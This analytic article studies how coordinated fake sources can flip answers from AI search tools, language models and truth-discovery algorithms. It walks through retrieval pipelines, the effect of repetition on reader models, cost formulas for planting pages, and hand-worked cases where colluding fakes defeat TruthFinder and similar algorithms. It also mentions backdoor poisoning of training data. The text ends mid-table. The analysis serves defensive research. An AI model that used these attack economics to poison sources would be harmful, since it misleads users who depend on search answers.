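# The cost of faking consensus to fool AI systems that rely on agreement among sources

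## What does it mean for an AI system to judge truth by agreement among sources?

Corroboration is the support that a claim gains when several sources assert it. Courts, historians and newsrooms rely on it, and so do many AI systems that answer factual questions. A chatbot that searches the web usually cannot check a fact against the world, so it tends to give the answer supported by most of the text it finds. Someone who wants it to give a false answer can therefore publish the same false claim under many names, so that one party looks like many sources. Security researchers call each of these false identities a Sybil. Researchers can measure, at least in part, how many Sybils an attacker needs, what they cost, and whether a well-covered subject costs more to attack than an obscure one.

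One such system is Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above ordinary search results. They reach more than two billion users, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026). The researchers ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in spring 2026. An Overview appeared for 13.7% of all searches and 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

### One question through an AI search tool

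In an invented example, a user asks what year the public library in the small town of Ardmoor opened. The true answer is 1931, but someone has planted pages that give 1947.

Most AI search tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers a question using documents fetched for it. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. Software rewrites the question into search queries, a search engine fetches candidate pages, another program scores them for relevance and credibility, and a language model writes an answer with citations.

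The tool rewrites the user's question and rarely searches for what the user typed. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, recorded the data that ChatGPT's website sends to the browser while it composes an answer. In the three newest of the four model settings they observed, no recorded search matched the user's words. GPT-5.5 Instant issued an average of 1.45 queries per answer. GPT-5.4 Thinking issued 11.82, usually over several rounds, with narrower searches in later rounds. Google calls its version "query fan-out" and gives the example of a user asking about a weedy lawn, where the model also searches for herbicides, chemical-free methods and prevention. For the library, the queries might be "Ardmoor public library history" and "Ardmoor library opening date". An attacker can only guess at these queries. When Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI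 Citations?*, sent 651 questions about US home internet to the small model GPT-5.4 nano through OpenAI's programming interface, the queries from two runs on the same day overlapped by only 2.7%.

The search then returns a pool of candidate pages. Jiang and colleagues counted about 23 main pages per answer for GPT-5.5 Instant and 74 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The pool changes from run to run. Over 20 runs of the same question, GPT-5.5 Instant fetched 132 different pages on average, and 44.5% of them appeared in only one run. A planted page about the library could therefore be among the candidates in one search and missing from the next.

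Ranking and selection narrow the pool of pages behind an answer. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question and cited 3. It cited 43.8% of the pages it had ranked first and 3.5% of those it had ranked eleventh to twentieth. Liu and colleagues counted more citations, with 12.6 per question for ChatGPT and a range across ten platforms from 6.5 for Qwen to 52.2 for Grok. The studies used different models, questions and counting rules, so the exact figures do not generalize well. Still, in nearly every case the tool narrows the whole web to some dozens of pages and then bases its answer on a small number of them.

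A tool's retrieval depth is the number of fetched documents it passes to the language model. Outsiders cannot see this number directly in a commercial product, but it presumably lies between the number of candidates and the number of citations, which they can see.

An attacker also cannot use an ordinary results page to infer which sources an AI system will select. Xu and colleagues found that nearly 30% of the websites cited by AI Overviews did not appear on the first page of Google results for the same search. Chen and Koudas could not find 97% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved in Google's top 50.

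In the last step, a language model called the reader model writes an answer from the selected text of the fetched documents. If four passages give 1931 and one gives 1947, it will most likely write 1931. If the proportions are reversed, the user probably gets 1947, with several citations supporting it. The model does not always follow the documents, though. Xu and colleagues split AI Overviews into 98,020 single claims and found no support in the cited pages for 11.0% of them.

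### What the model already holds from training

Web text also affects answers more slowly, through pretraining. Before releasing a language model, developers collect an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next word well. In the process, the weights come to store facts, which is why a model can name the capital of France without searching. Developers finalize the training text before release, so a page planted today can affect only models that have yet to be trained.

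How well a model recalls a fact depends partly on how often the fact appears in its training text. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) summarises earlier work in which recall rose with both model size and topic frequency. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing mentions of people, places and things through training text, supports the general pattern, though models forgot some facts that occurred more than a thousand times and learned some that occurred ten times or fewer.

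A single answer can draw on both search results and the model's memory. In tests by Chen and Koudas, ChatGPT's own search had returned all 22,315 of the web addresses it cited. Yet in 46% of the cases where it mentioned a brand the user had not named, no cited page mentioned the brand either, so the name came from memory. Memory also influenced the searches. The model included a brand in its queries 67% of the time when it would have recommended that brand without searching, compared with 11% otherwise. The tests used commercial questions and small models, so the percentages may well differ for historical facts or larger models.

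A model's memory sometimes conflicts with the text it is given. Earlier experiments, which *Memory vs. Context?* re-examines, found that the more often a subject appeared in training, the more likely the model was to keep its memorised answer when the prompt contradicted it. The effect varied across a wider set of models, and rephrasing the question could change the result substantially. Frequency in training therefore gives some protection against planted pages, but how much is uncertain. A model has seen the Eiffel Tower's opening year many times, so it may resist a page that gives the wrong one. It has seen almost nothing about the Ardmoor library, so its answer will depend on whatever the search returns.

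### Where agreement enters

In the most literal form, engineers program the software to take a vote among sources. In 2022 Google announced a system like this for featured snippets, the boxed extracts at the top of a results page. It compares the highlighted words with other high-quality sources to see whether they agree on the fact, even in different wording. More elaborate truth-discovery algorithms simultaneously estimate which claims are true and which sources are reliable. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) lists "corroborating web results" among the protections for AI Overviews. It also says that where the vast majority of material on the web takes one view, answers in AI Mode, Google's conversational search, may reflect that imbalance.

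A reader model can also favour repeated claims without being programmed to. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models two conflicting tables about a fictional person, place or event, one attributed to a government agency and the other to a social media user, and asked which value was right. The models leaned towards the agency. When the researchers added a second copy of the social media table under another user's name, all 13 switched sides, with an average shift of about 34 percentage points. Attributing the extra copy to the same user still shifted them by 30 points, while putting both users' names above a single table shifted them by only 6. Most of the effect therefore came from repeating the text, and very little from the number of people behind it.

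Models rely less on agreement among sources when they already know about the subject. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) asked models to judge false claims with varying numbers of supporting news reports. The model phi4 accepted 21% of claims about invented people after one report and 90% after three identical reprints. For false versions of known facts, three reprints raised its acceptance rate only from 7% to 24%. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% of the claims about invented people after a single report, so reprints could add little. Both models are well behind those of late 2026, so the percentages are better read as evidence of the mechanism than as current rates.

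Agreement among sources also matters earlier, when a search engine ranks pages. A search engine that counts links treats each one as a vote for a page, whatever the page claims. Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results* describes links or references from other prominent websites as generally a good sign that information is trustworthy, and Google still lists PageRank, its original link-based method, among its core ranking systems. Its generative features use these systems too. Links seem to matter more for some products than for others. In Chen and Koudas's data, a page with one standard deviation more websites linking to it had 33.7% more citations from Gemini but only 3.7% more from ChatGPT. They counted the links after the citations, however, so the data don't show which came first.

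Pretraining has no step that compares sources. Agreement affects the model through how often an answer appears in the training text, though not as a plain vote. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) starts from the observation that models tend to prefer the correct answer even when their training text contains contradictory ones. Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose half the documents are right and the other half spread their errors evenly over N different wrong answers. A model that simply reproduced these frequencies would give the right answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.5/N. With ten wrong answers, each would get 0.05. Honest mistakes scatter in this way, but a coordinated lie repeats a single wrong answer, so N is 1 and the correct answer loses its advantage. Using a measure that removes this effect, the paper still found a 59.0% preference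 for correct answers over random errors in a model with 86 million parameters, and nothing better than chance in smaller ones. All of these models are tiny by present standards.

### The terms and the cost formula

Genuine support is the number of honest sources that assert the true answer to a question. Prominence is how much genuine coverage a topic has, on the web or in a training corpus. Questions about prominent topics usually have more genuine support, but not always. A film star is prominent, but the name of her first school may rest on one old interview. A data void is a question on which little credible material exists. Google acknowledges the problem and has tried to keep AI Overviews from appearing on such searches. A BBC journalist's joke page about hot-dog eating, quoted in Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), suggests that it has not fully succeeded.

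The flip threshold, written k\*, is the smallest number of coordinated fake sources that changes the system's answer. The acceptance probability, written p, is the chance that one planted item reaches the place where it can have an effect. For a search tool, this means that the page stays online, enters the index, and makes it through fetching and selection into the text that the reader model receives. For pretraining, it means that the developers' crawler collects the page and their filters keep it. With a price for each attempt, these give the cost:

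**total cost = k\* × price per attempt / p**

The division by p is there because an attacker who succeeds with probability p needs 1/p attempts, on average, for each success.

Suppose three planted pages are enough to change the answer, each attempt to plant one costs $10, and one attempt in five succeeds. The attacker then needs an average of 3 / 0.2 = 15 attempts, which cost $150. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, 15 of them yield at least three successes only about 60% of the time. Thirty attempts, for $300, raise the chance to about 96%. Assuming independence favors the attacker, since a website that detects one fake account may delete the whole batch. The formula also leaves out fixed costs, such as finding out which sites a given tool tends to cite.

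### How the threshold might change with prominence

There are three candidate answers, and they differ enormously for well-covered topics.

The number of fake sources an attacker needs could grow in proportion to the number of honest ones. If a system counted every source on the web and sided with the majority, an attacker facing g honest sources would need g + 1 fake ones.

The number of planted items needed to fool the system could stay constant however much honest material surrounds them. The best-known evidence for this comes from training, where about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor (a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger phrase is present) in models of several sizes.

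The number of documents a system reads could limit how many pages an attacker must plant. Suppose a tool passes d documents to a reader model that follows the majority, and planted pages can displace honest ones. For an obscure question with few honest sources, the attacker needs one more page than there are honest sources. For any question, the attacker never needs more than a majority of the d places. If the tool passes five documents, three planted pages are enough, whether there are ten honest sources or ten thousand.

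The table gives the thresholds for invented cases, with the constant set at 50 and the retrieval depth at five.

| Honest sources | k\* if proportional | k\* if constant | k\* if capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50 | 2 |
| 10 | 11 | 50 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 50 | 3 |

At $10 an attempt and p = 0.2, the bottom row comes to $50,050, $2,500 and $150.

The last of these figures is probably too low, because p may not stay constant. A thousand honest pages compete for the same five places, and a planted page has to outrank most of them. If p fell from 0.2 to 0.002, the capped attack would cost $15,000 with k\* still at three. Prominence can therefore protect a topic by raising k\* or by lowering p. An experiment that gives planted documents directly to the reader model in effect sets p to 1, so it can measure only the effect on k\*. Which pattern holds has to be tested separately for truth-discovery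 algorithms, link-based ranking, retrieval and training.

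## When is agreement between sources evidence, and when is it repetition?

All three candidate thresholds start from a count of sources. The oldest mathematical argument for counting them is the Condorcet jury theorem, published in 1785. It assumes that each voter on a yes-or-no question has the same chance of being right, which is above one half, and that the voters' errors are independent. Independence means that once the true answer is fixed, one person's vote gives no clue to another's. Under these assumptions, the chance that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows. If each voter is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time in a group of three, 94.2% in a group of five and 98.8% in a group of eleven.

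The theorem gives the reliability of a vote before anyone has cast it. An AI system has the reports already and needs to know how far to believe them. For independent sources, Bayes' theorem (the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence) gives a simple answer in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 80% corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. Each source that supports the claim multiplies the odds by q/(1 − q), where q is the chance that the source is right, and each source against it divides them by the same amount. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

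**log-odds after = log-odds before + (sources for − sources against) × ln(q / (1 − q))**

With q at 0.8, each supporting source adds ln 4, or about 1.39, to the log odds. Suppose the Ardmoor library opened in either 1931 or 1947, and both years start out equally likely. One source for 1931 raises that year's probability to 80%, two raise it to 94.1%, and three raise it to 98.5%. Ten put the odds above a million to one. A claim that starts with a probability of one in a thousand reaches roughly even odds after five agreeing sources and 99.9% after ten.

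*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) gives a formula for the classical model in which only the margin of votes matters, so ten votes to none is exactly as convincing as 1,010 to 1,000. A system that followed this rule would therefore have the proportional flip threshold, favoring the false answer once there was one more fake source than honest ones. Two more fakes would raise its confidence in the false answer from 80% to 98.5%.

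The formula doesn't account for where the reports came from. Ten people who each checked the town archive produce ten reports for 1931, and so does one person who posts the same sentence under ten names. The formula gives a probability of 99.9999% in both cases, but it should still be 80% when one person posted all ten reports.

### Honest sources with shared evidence

Independence can fail without any dishonesty. Dietrich and List compare a jury whose members each find a separate piece of evidence at the crime scene with a jury whose members all hear the same evidence in court. They think most real juries and many expert panels resemble the second. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, the hair may mislead every juror, and adding more jurors would not help. An observer who knows that the defendant is guilty and learns that ten jurors have voted to acquit would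 infer that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh to acquit as well. If the votes were independent, as Condorcet assumed, the first ten would give the observer no reason to expect that.

In Dietrich and List's model, the truth influences the evidence, which in turn influences the votes. Each juror has a better than even chance of reading the evidence as an ideal observer would. As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to reach that ideal reading, which is wrong whenever the evidence is misleading. The chance of a correct verdict can therefore only approach the chance that the evidence points to the truth. If a court requires 95% confidence and the evidence can support only 90%, even a unanimous jury of ten million is not enough to convict.

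The table applies this to the library, again starting from even odds. A single source is right 80% of the time in every column. The third column assumes that all the sources read the same document, which is right 90% of the time, and that each source reads it correctly 87.5% of the time.

| Agreeing sources | Independent | Separate readings of one document | Copies of one report |
|---|---|---|---|
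| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 94.1% | 88.4% | 80% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 89.8% | 80% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 90.0% | 80% |
| 10 | 99.9999% | 90.0% | 80% |

When several reports rely on the same document, a second reading helps guard against misreading. After the third, nearly all the remaining doubt is about the document itself. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) calls this shared starting point an evidence root. An evidence root can be an original observation or a document, and any number of reports can be based, directly or indirectly, on it.

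### Why independent agreement is so persuasive

Philosophers have long asked how individually unreliable witnesses can make a strong case together. Erik Olsson's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, traces the modern debate to C. I. Lewis. In 1946 Lewis argued that independent agreement is persuasive because a false witness could tell many different stories, so two false witnesses will rarely tell the same one.

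Suppose the library could have opened in any of 100 years, and each witness names the right year 20% of the time and otherwise picks a wrong one at random. After one report, the year named has a 20% chance of being right. If two independent witnesses name the same year, the chance rises to 86%, and if three do, it rises to 99.4%. With 1,000 possible years, two matching reports give a 98.4% chance, although any given year was less likely to begin with. *Testimony*, a chapter from 2003, discusses this as "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning, in which a less plausible report can deserve more confidence than a plausible one if several independent witnesses make it.

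This inference fails when the sources are coordinated. Three accounts run by one unreliable witness will give the same year whether it is right or wrong, so their agreement adds no evidence and the figure stays at 20%. A system that assumes its sources are independent makes its worst errors on specific claims, such as dates and numbers, because accidental agreement is least likely on those claims.

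Lewis also thought that each witness needed some initial credibility. Laurence BonJour disagreed, arguing in 1985 that enough agreement among independent witnesses could be convincing even if none of them had any. Olsson proved in 2002 that Lewis was right, given the standard definition of independence. A witness with no credibility is as likely to make a claim when it is false as when it is true, so under the log-odds rule each report multiplies the odds by 1, and even a thousand reports leave them unchanged. Some philosophers reject that definition or the use of probability here, but I think few would want a search tool that relied on BonJour's view.

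Reports can also fit together more or less well without being identical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two impossibility theorems about scoring this fit, one by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann and one by Olsson. They show that no score can guarantee that a better-fitting set of reports is more likely to be true, even when the sources are independent, somewhat credible and otherwise equal. In Bovens and Hartmann's proof, which of two sets is more probable depends on how reliable the sources are. An AI system therefore can't judge how likely a set of reports is to be true by their fit alone.

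A repeated report from one source is sometimes stronger evidence than a report from a second source. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, consider a measuring instrument that is either perfectly reliable or gives random readings, and nobody knows which. A second positive reading from the same instrument makes it less likely that the first was luck. If r is the chance that an instrument is reliable and a is the chance that a random one gives a positive reading, a repeat from the same instrument provides more support than a positive reading from a new one when 2(1 − r)(1 − a) is above 1, and less when it is below 1. For example, if r = 0.2, a = 0.1 and the instruments directly test a hypothesis that starts at 50%, two positive readings from one instrument raise its probability to 96.3%, while one from each of two instruments raises it only to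 92.5%.

This result gives little support for counting web pages as evidence, because it requires an unreliable instrument to produce a new random reading each time. A liar or a copied page always repeats the earlier answer, so the repeat adds no evidence. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) also points out that the result covers only instruments that are either perfectly reliable or fully random.

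People can allow for connections between sources when they know about them. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, found that participants trusted agreeing sources less after learning that the sources had a common background, such as having attended the same poor school. People often do worse without such a prompt. Bara cites experiments by Enke and Zimmermann in which participants counted information from a common source twice. An attacker who runs many sites therefore has a strong reason to hide what connects them.

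### Bara's definition of an epistemic Sybil

Bara puts the difference between evidence and repetition into a definition. Let Θ (theta) be the unknown fact, R the reports that a system already has, and Z one more report. Z is an epistemic Sybil if

**I(Θ; Z | R) = 0**

The quantity on the left is called conditional mutual information. It measures how much, on average, reading Z reduces uncertainty about Θ for someone who already has R.

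An epistemic Sybil differs from an ordinary Sybil, which is a false identity. A newspaper that honestly reprints an agency story is an epistemic Sybil if the system already has the original, even if the newspaper rewords it heavily, but a fake account that posts a genuine new photograph of the library's foundation stone is not an epistemic Sybil. If a planted page would have given 1947 regardless of the true year, it carries no information about the year, even if it is the first page on the subject.

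Bara's no-minting proposition limits what any number of retellings can add. If a set of reports Y comes from a body of evidence E and from nothing else, then

**I(Θ; Y) ≤ I(Θ; E)**

This follows from the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. Someone who has E learns nothing more about Θ from Y, so E and Y together hold exactly as much information about Θ as E alone. They also hold at least as much as Y alone, so Y can't hold more than E.

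A source that is right 80% of the time on an evenly balanced yes-or-no question provides about 0.28 of the one bit of information needed for certainty. A thousand summaries, translations and reposts of that source together provide no more than that, as long as they draw on nothing else. Text written by a language model may not meet this condition. Bara notes that a model asked to paraphrase a report may correct it using what it learned in training, and the paraphrase then contains evidence that the original lacked.

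### Why the reports alone cannot settle the matter

If a system could identify which reports were copies, it could avoid counting them twice. Bara proves that no method can always identify copies from the reports alone.

Two reports both give 1931, each from a source that is right 80% of the time. The probability that 1931 is correct is 80% if one report is a copy of the other and 94.1% if they are independent. The system receives the same two reports in both cases, so a fixed rule must return the same probability. In at least one case, that probability will be wrong by at least half the gap, or about 7 percentage points. With ten reports, the correct probability is 80% for copies and almost 100% for independent findings, so this unavoidable error rises to about 10 points. Adding randomness to the rule doesn't help, because the average errors in the two cases must still add up to at least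 the whole gap.

The proof concerns the worst case. If half of all pairs of reports were copies, a system could answer 86% whenever two reports agreed and still be right on average. But an attacker can raise that proportion by publishing more copies, so an estimate based on the usual rate of copying will fail under attack. Similarity between texts can still be a useful clue to copying, as Bara accepts, and copy-detection algorithms add assumptions about how copiers behave.

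### How much another dependent report is worth

Most reports on the web fall between perfect copies and fully independent accounts. Bara's model of these in-between cases covers numerical estimates. Each report contains one error from the shared root and another from whoever read the root. Let v be the variance of a single report's total error (the average squared error), and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the errors of any two reports. If the reading errors are independent, ρ is the share of the variance that comes from the root.

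To find the variance of the average of m reports, add up m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to ρv, and divide by m²:

(mv + m(m − 1)ρv) / m² = v(1 + ρ(m − 1)) / m

The average of n independent reports would have a variance of v/n. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for n gives the number of independent reports to which the m dependent ones are equivalent:

**effective number of reports = m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))**

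If ρ is 0, all m reports count in full, and if ρ is 1, they count as one. As m grows, the effective number of reports approaches 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.7, two reports count as 1.18 independent ones, eight count as 1.36 and 32 count as 1.41, and the limit is about 1.43. Even with ρ = 0.1, 32 reports count as only 7.8, and the limit is 10.

Survey statisticians have used the same correction since at least the 1960s. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) found that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that this number often has a very low upper limit. The formula is exact only if the errors follow a normal distribution and every pair is equally correlated. Web pages are unlikely to meet either condition, so the formula is at best a rough guide for them.

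The discount applies to honest pages as well, which complicates the idea that prominence protects a topic. Suppose a thousand honest pages give 1931, all taken from one town history. An attacker would need 1,001 fakes to make a system that counts pages answer 1947. But a system that counts evidence roots would find only one for 1931, so two invented documents with no visible connection could be enough. Counting roots probably makes each fake harder to produce, since a convincing original document takes more work than a repost, but it can greatly reduce the number of fakes needed when many honest pages share a few roots. Bara acknowledges that attackers can fabricate roots too, unless something restricts their creation, such as authentication or a requirement to spend resources.

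### Bara's experiments with a language model

Bara tested these ideas in more than 20,000 calls to a small language model. The model read short memos about a fictional company and estimated its quarterly revenue. Each memo gave the revenue of one business segment directly, a second as a percentage of the first, and a third as growth over the previous quarter, so the model had to calculate the total. Bara drew a true revenue for each company at random and added an error to produce the memo's figures. Each memo was therefore an evidence root that could be wrong, and the model's arithmetic added further errors.

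A statistical formula that treated the model's estimates as independent combined them into a range meant to contain a company's true revenue 95% of the time. Across 300 fictional companies, the range contained the true revenue 94.0% of the time with one estimate per company, but only 26.3% of the time with 32 estimates from the same memo. The additional estimates made the range far narrower but made the average estimate only slightly more accurate.

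Bara then held the number of estimates at 16 and varied the number of memos behind them. Coverage was 0.400 with one memo and 0.927 with 16 independent memos, the same as for a formula that accounted for which estimates shared a memo. So the overconfidence came from reusing one memo rather than from the number of estimates.

Rereading a memo helped less than Bara's simplest model predicted because the language model tended to repeat its own mistakes. Its reading errors had a correlation of 0.719. Combined with the error in the memo, that implies an overall error correlation (ρ) of about 0.81, which makes 32 readings worth about 1.2 independent reports. They would have been worth about 2.9 if the reading errors had been independent. A formula that allowed for the repeated mistakes kept coverage between 0.940 and 0.953, but Bara decided to test it only after the simpler version had failed.

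Another experiment tested whether software could tell from the text of reports whether they shared a source. For each of 200 fictional companies, Bara produced sets of four reports in a 2 × 2 design that varied whether the reports came from one memo or four and whether their explanations had similar or different wording. Deduplication software converted each explanation into a list of numbers representing its meaning and grouped the explanations whose numbers were close. Ideally, the number of groups would have matched the number of memos. Changing the wording changed the average number of groups by 1.425, while going from one memo to four changed it by 0.040, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

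Changing the software's similarity threshold did not solve the problem. At every setting, the software either merged at least 84.6% of the similarly worded pairs from different memos or separated at least 84.6% of the differently worded pairs from the same memo.

The design made a result like this very likely. To vary the wording without affecting the estimates, Bara replaced the model's explanations with stock text that took nothing from the particular report. This left the software almost no trace of the text's origin to find, whereas real copies often keep an odd phrase or a mistake from the original. The test is most relevant to an attacker who has removed all such traces, and it does not measure how often deduplication fails on ordinary web pages.

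These experiments used only synthetic documents from a single kind of task, read by one small model. The reports were also honest attempts at the right answer, and a formula combined them, so we can't use the drop in coverage to calculate how many fake pages would change a chatbot's answer. Reader models do seem to make a similar mistake, though, as Schuster and colleagues showed in their tests with repeated tables.

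## How many coordinated liars does it take to flip a truth-discovery algorithm?

A plain vote counts every source equally. Truth-discovery algorithms also estimate how reliable each source is, without knowing in advance which claims are true. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) says these algorithms share a general principle. A source that often provides trustworthy information gets a high reliability score, and a claim from high-scoring sources is more likely to be selected as true. Because source scores and claim scores depend on each other, the algorithms start from a guess, usually that all sources are equally reliable, and update the two sets of scores in turn until they settle.

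When sources are honest, the extra step of estimating their reliability often helps. Li, Li and colleagues, in *Resolving Conflicts in Heterogeneous Data by Truth Discovery and Source Reliability Estimation* (2014), give an example in which three databases list the cities and heights of five people. Two put Joe in New York and one puts him in Washington. A majority vote would choose New York. But the database that lists Washington does best on the rest of the table, so their algorithm, CRH, gives it more weight and correctly chooses Washington.

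An attacker can exploit the same circle. When fake sources agree with one another, each of them makes the others look reliable.

### TruthFinder, worked by hand

Xiaoxin Yin, Jiawei Han and Philip Yu published one of the first of these algorithms, TruthFinder, in 2007. It gives each website a trust score between 0 and 1 and repeats three calculations:

**weight of a site = −ln(1 − trust)**

**confidence in a claim = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ × total weight of the sites making it))**

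**new trust of a site = average confidence in its claims**

TruthFinder uses a logarithm because it treats sources as independent. If two sites are each right 90% of the time, the chance that both are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1, and adding the sites' weights is the same as multiplying those chances. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), point out that this measures the chance that at least one supporter is right and ignores the sites that disagree. The resulting confidence is much too high, so TruthFinder reduces it with a dampening factor, γ (gamma). The usual settings are a γ of 0.3 and a starting trust of 0.9 for every site. The full algorithm also lets similar claims support each other, which the example below leaves out.

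Suppose seven websites give a date for the Ardmoor library. Four are honest and give 1931, and each also dates two other buildings that no other site covers. The other three are fake, give 1947, and contain nothing else.

| | Four honest sites (1931) | Three fake sites (1947) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting trust of each site | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Round 1: weight of each site | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Round 1: total weight for the year | 9.21 | 6.91 |
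| Round 1: confidence in the year | 0.941 | 0.888 |
| Round 1: confidence in each other claim | 0.666 | none made |
| New trust of each site | 0.758 | 0.888 |
| Round 2: weight of each site | 1.42 | 2.19 |
| Round 2: total weight for the year | 5.67 | 6.57 |
| Round 2: confidence in the year | 0.846 | 0.878 |

In round 1, 1931 leads because more sites support it. TruthFinder then lowers its trust in the honest sites because no other site confirms their other claims. Every claim on a fake site has support from two other sites, so the fake sites keep most of their trust, and in round 2 three fake sites outweigh four honest ones. A third round widens their lead from 0.90 to 1.69.

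The honest sites would have kept their lead if they had given a date only for the library. TruthFinder in effect penalizes a site for including facts that other sites don't, which seems a serious weakness because real local-history sites are full of such facts.

### How CRH, CATD and ACCU weigh sources

CRH calculates each source's error by adding up how far its claims lie from the current best estimates. It then sets the source's weight to minus the logarithm of its share of the total error across all sources. If three sources account for 10%, 30% and 60% of the error, their weights are 2.30, 1.20 and 0.51. The first source can outvote the other two combined, as in Joe's case.

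CATD deals with sources that have made too few claims to judge. Such sources are common. *A Confidence-Aware Approach for Truth Discovery on Long-Tail Data* (2014), by Li, Li and colleagues, describes a set of biographical facts from Wikipedia's edit histories in which 607,819 contributors had made 1,372,066 claims, or just over two each. A perfect record based on one claim is very weak evidence that a contributor is reliable. CATD therefore bases a source's weight on a cautious estimate of its accuracy, using the edge of a confidence interval, which is very wide for a source with few claims. At the usual 95% level, a source with one claim gets roughly 1/750 of the weight of a source with 100 claims and the same average error. A new site with a single page about the library would hardly count, so an attacker would have to give each fake source a longer record.

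ACCU, from Dong and colleagues' paper, estimates each source's accuracy A, the chance that a claim it makes is true. If a question has n possible wrong answers, each supporting source adds

**ln(nA / (1 − A))**

to the score of its answer. With n = 1, this is the log-odds rule for independent sources. With more wrong answers, agreement counts for more, for the reason Lewis gave. With 100 wrong answers, a source that is right 80% of the time adds 5.99, and one that is right only 20% of the time still adds 3.22. ACCU thus gives more than half the normal weight to a source that it believes is usually wrong.

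### The proportional threshold

Maguluri, Kommuri and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Typing as a PostgreSQL Table Access Method*, estimated how many colluding sources it takes to defeat each of these four algorithms. Their result is close to the proportional pattern, in which the cost of an attack rises in step with genuine support:

**k\* ≈ ρ × the number of honest sources giving the true answer in its most common form**

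Here ρ is a constant for each algorithm, unrelated to the correlation in Bara's formula. It is about 1 for TruthFinder, CATD and ACCU, and sometimes lower for TruthFinder. For CRH it is about 1 + 1/ln(number of questions), or 1.14 with 1,000 questions. Under the theorem, the right-hand side is an approximate upper limit on k\*, so an attacker may need fewer fakes than that.

Honest sources may write the same answer differently. Some bookstores list an author as "O'Leary, Timothy J." and others as "Timothy J O'Leary". An algorithm that compares text exactly splits the honest support between the two, while an attacker can give every fake the same spelling. The attacker then has to beat only the support for the most common honest spelling, which can be well below the total honest support.

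The theorem depends on the coalition's total weight rising with every added member. In TruthFinder, each member adds a positive amount, and the members' agreement also raises their trust. CRH sets a source's weight to minus the logarithm of its share of the total error. That share is always below 100%, so the weight is positive even for a source that lies constantly. In CATD, a coalition's total weight grows in proportion to its size. In ACCU, a source's weight is positive whenever its accuracy A is above 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of wrong answers to the question. With 100 wrong answers, that threshold is below 1%. In these cases, distrust can slow the growth of the coalition's total weight but can't stop it.

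ACCU behaves differently on yes-or-no questions, where n is 1 and a source's weight becomes negative once A falls below one half. A source that always lies on these questions is as informative as one that always tells the truth, provided the algorithm correctly identifies which it is.

### Tests on bookstores and tweets

Maguluri and colleagues tested the threshold by adding fake sources to two collections of real claims. They wrote their own versions of the four algorithms. On the tweets described below, with no fake sources added, their versions of CRH and CATD came within 0.3 percentage points of published results.

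The first collection, Book-Author, holds the author lists that 895 online bookstores gave for 1,265 books. The correct authors are known for 100 of them. For the median book, 4 honest listings gave the correct answer in its most common form, so the predicted threshold was between 3 and 5. For each book, all the fakes gave the same wrong author. The table shows precision, the share of the 100 books for which the algorithm chose the right authors.

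| Colluding fakes | TruthFinder | ACCU | CATD | CRH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.530 | 0.530 | 0.550 | 0.580 |
| 3 | 0.470 | 0.530 | 0.550 | 0.590 |
| 5 | 0.120 | 0.290 | 0.420 | 0.590 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.060 | 0.100 | 0.230 |

The algorithms got little more than half the books right even with one fake, so the task was hard from the start. The accuracy of TruthFinder and ACCU fell sharply at five fakes, roughly as predicted, while CRH's accuracy held until five fakes and had fallen by the time there were ten.

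The number of matching listings varied widely around the median, though. A tenth of the books had about 18 or more, and a one-for-one rule should have protected those from ten fakes. CATD's 0.100 fits that rule, but TruthFinder got only one book in a hundred right. Coalitions much smaller than the honest group were apparently enough to flip it, as in the library example.

The collapse depended on coordination. When each fake named a different wrong author on the same books, precision stayed flat from one fake to ten, at 0.530 for TruthFinder and ACCU, 0.550 for CATD and 0.580 for CRH. The fakes couldn't build up trust because none of them agreed.

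The second collection came from a 2017 survey by Yudian Zheng and colleagues. Eighty-five paid workers judged whether the sentiment of 1,000 tweets was positive, giving about 20 labels per tweet. The median tweet had 14 correct labels, and Maguluri and colleagues predicted a collapse between 14 and 20 fakes.

| Colluding fakes | TruthFinder | ACCU | CATD | CRH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.905 | 0.964 | 0.955 | 0.953 |
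| 3 | 0.690 | 0.997 | 0.953 | 0.951 |
| 5 | 0.557 | 1.000 | 0.948 | 0.951 |
| 10 | 0.494 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.951 |
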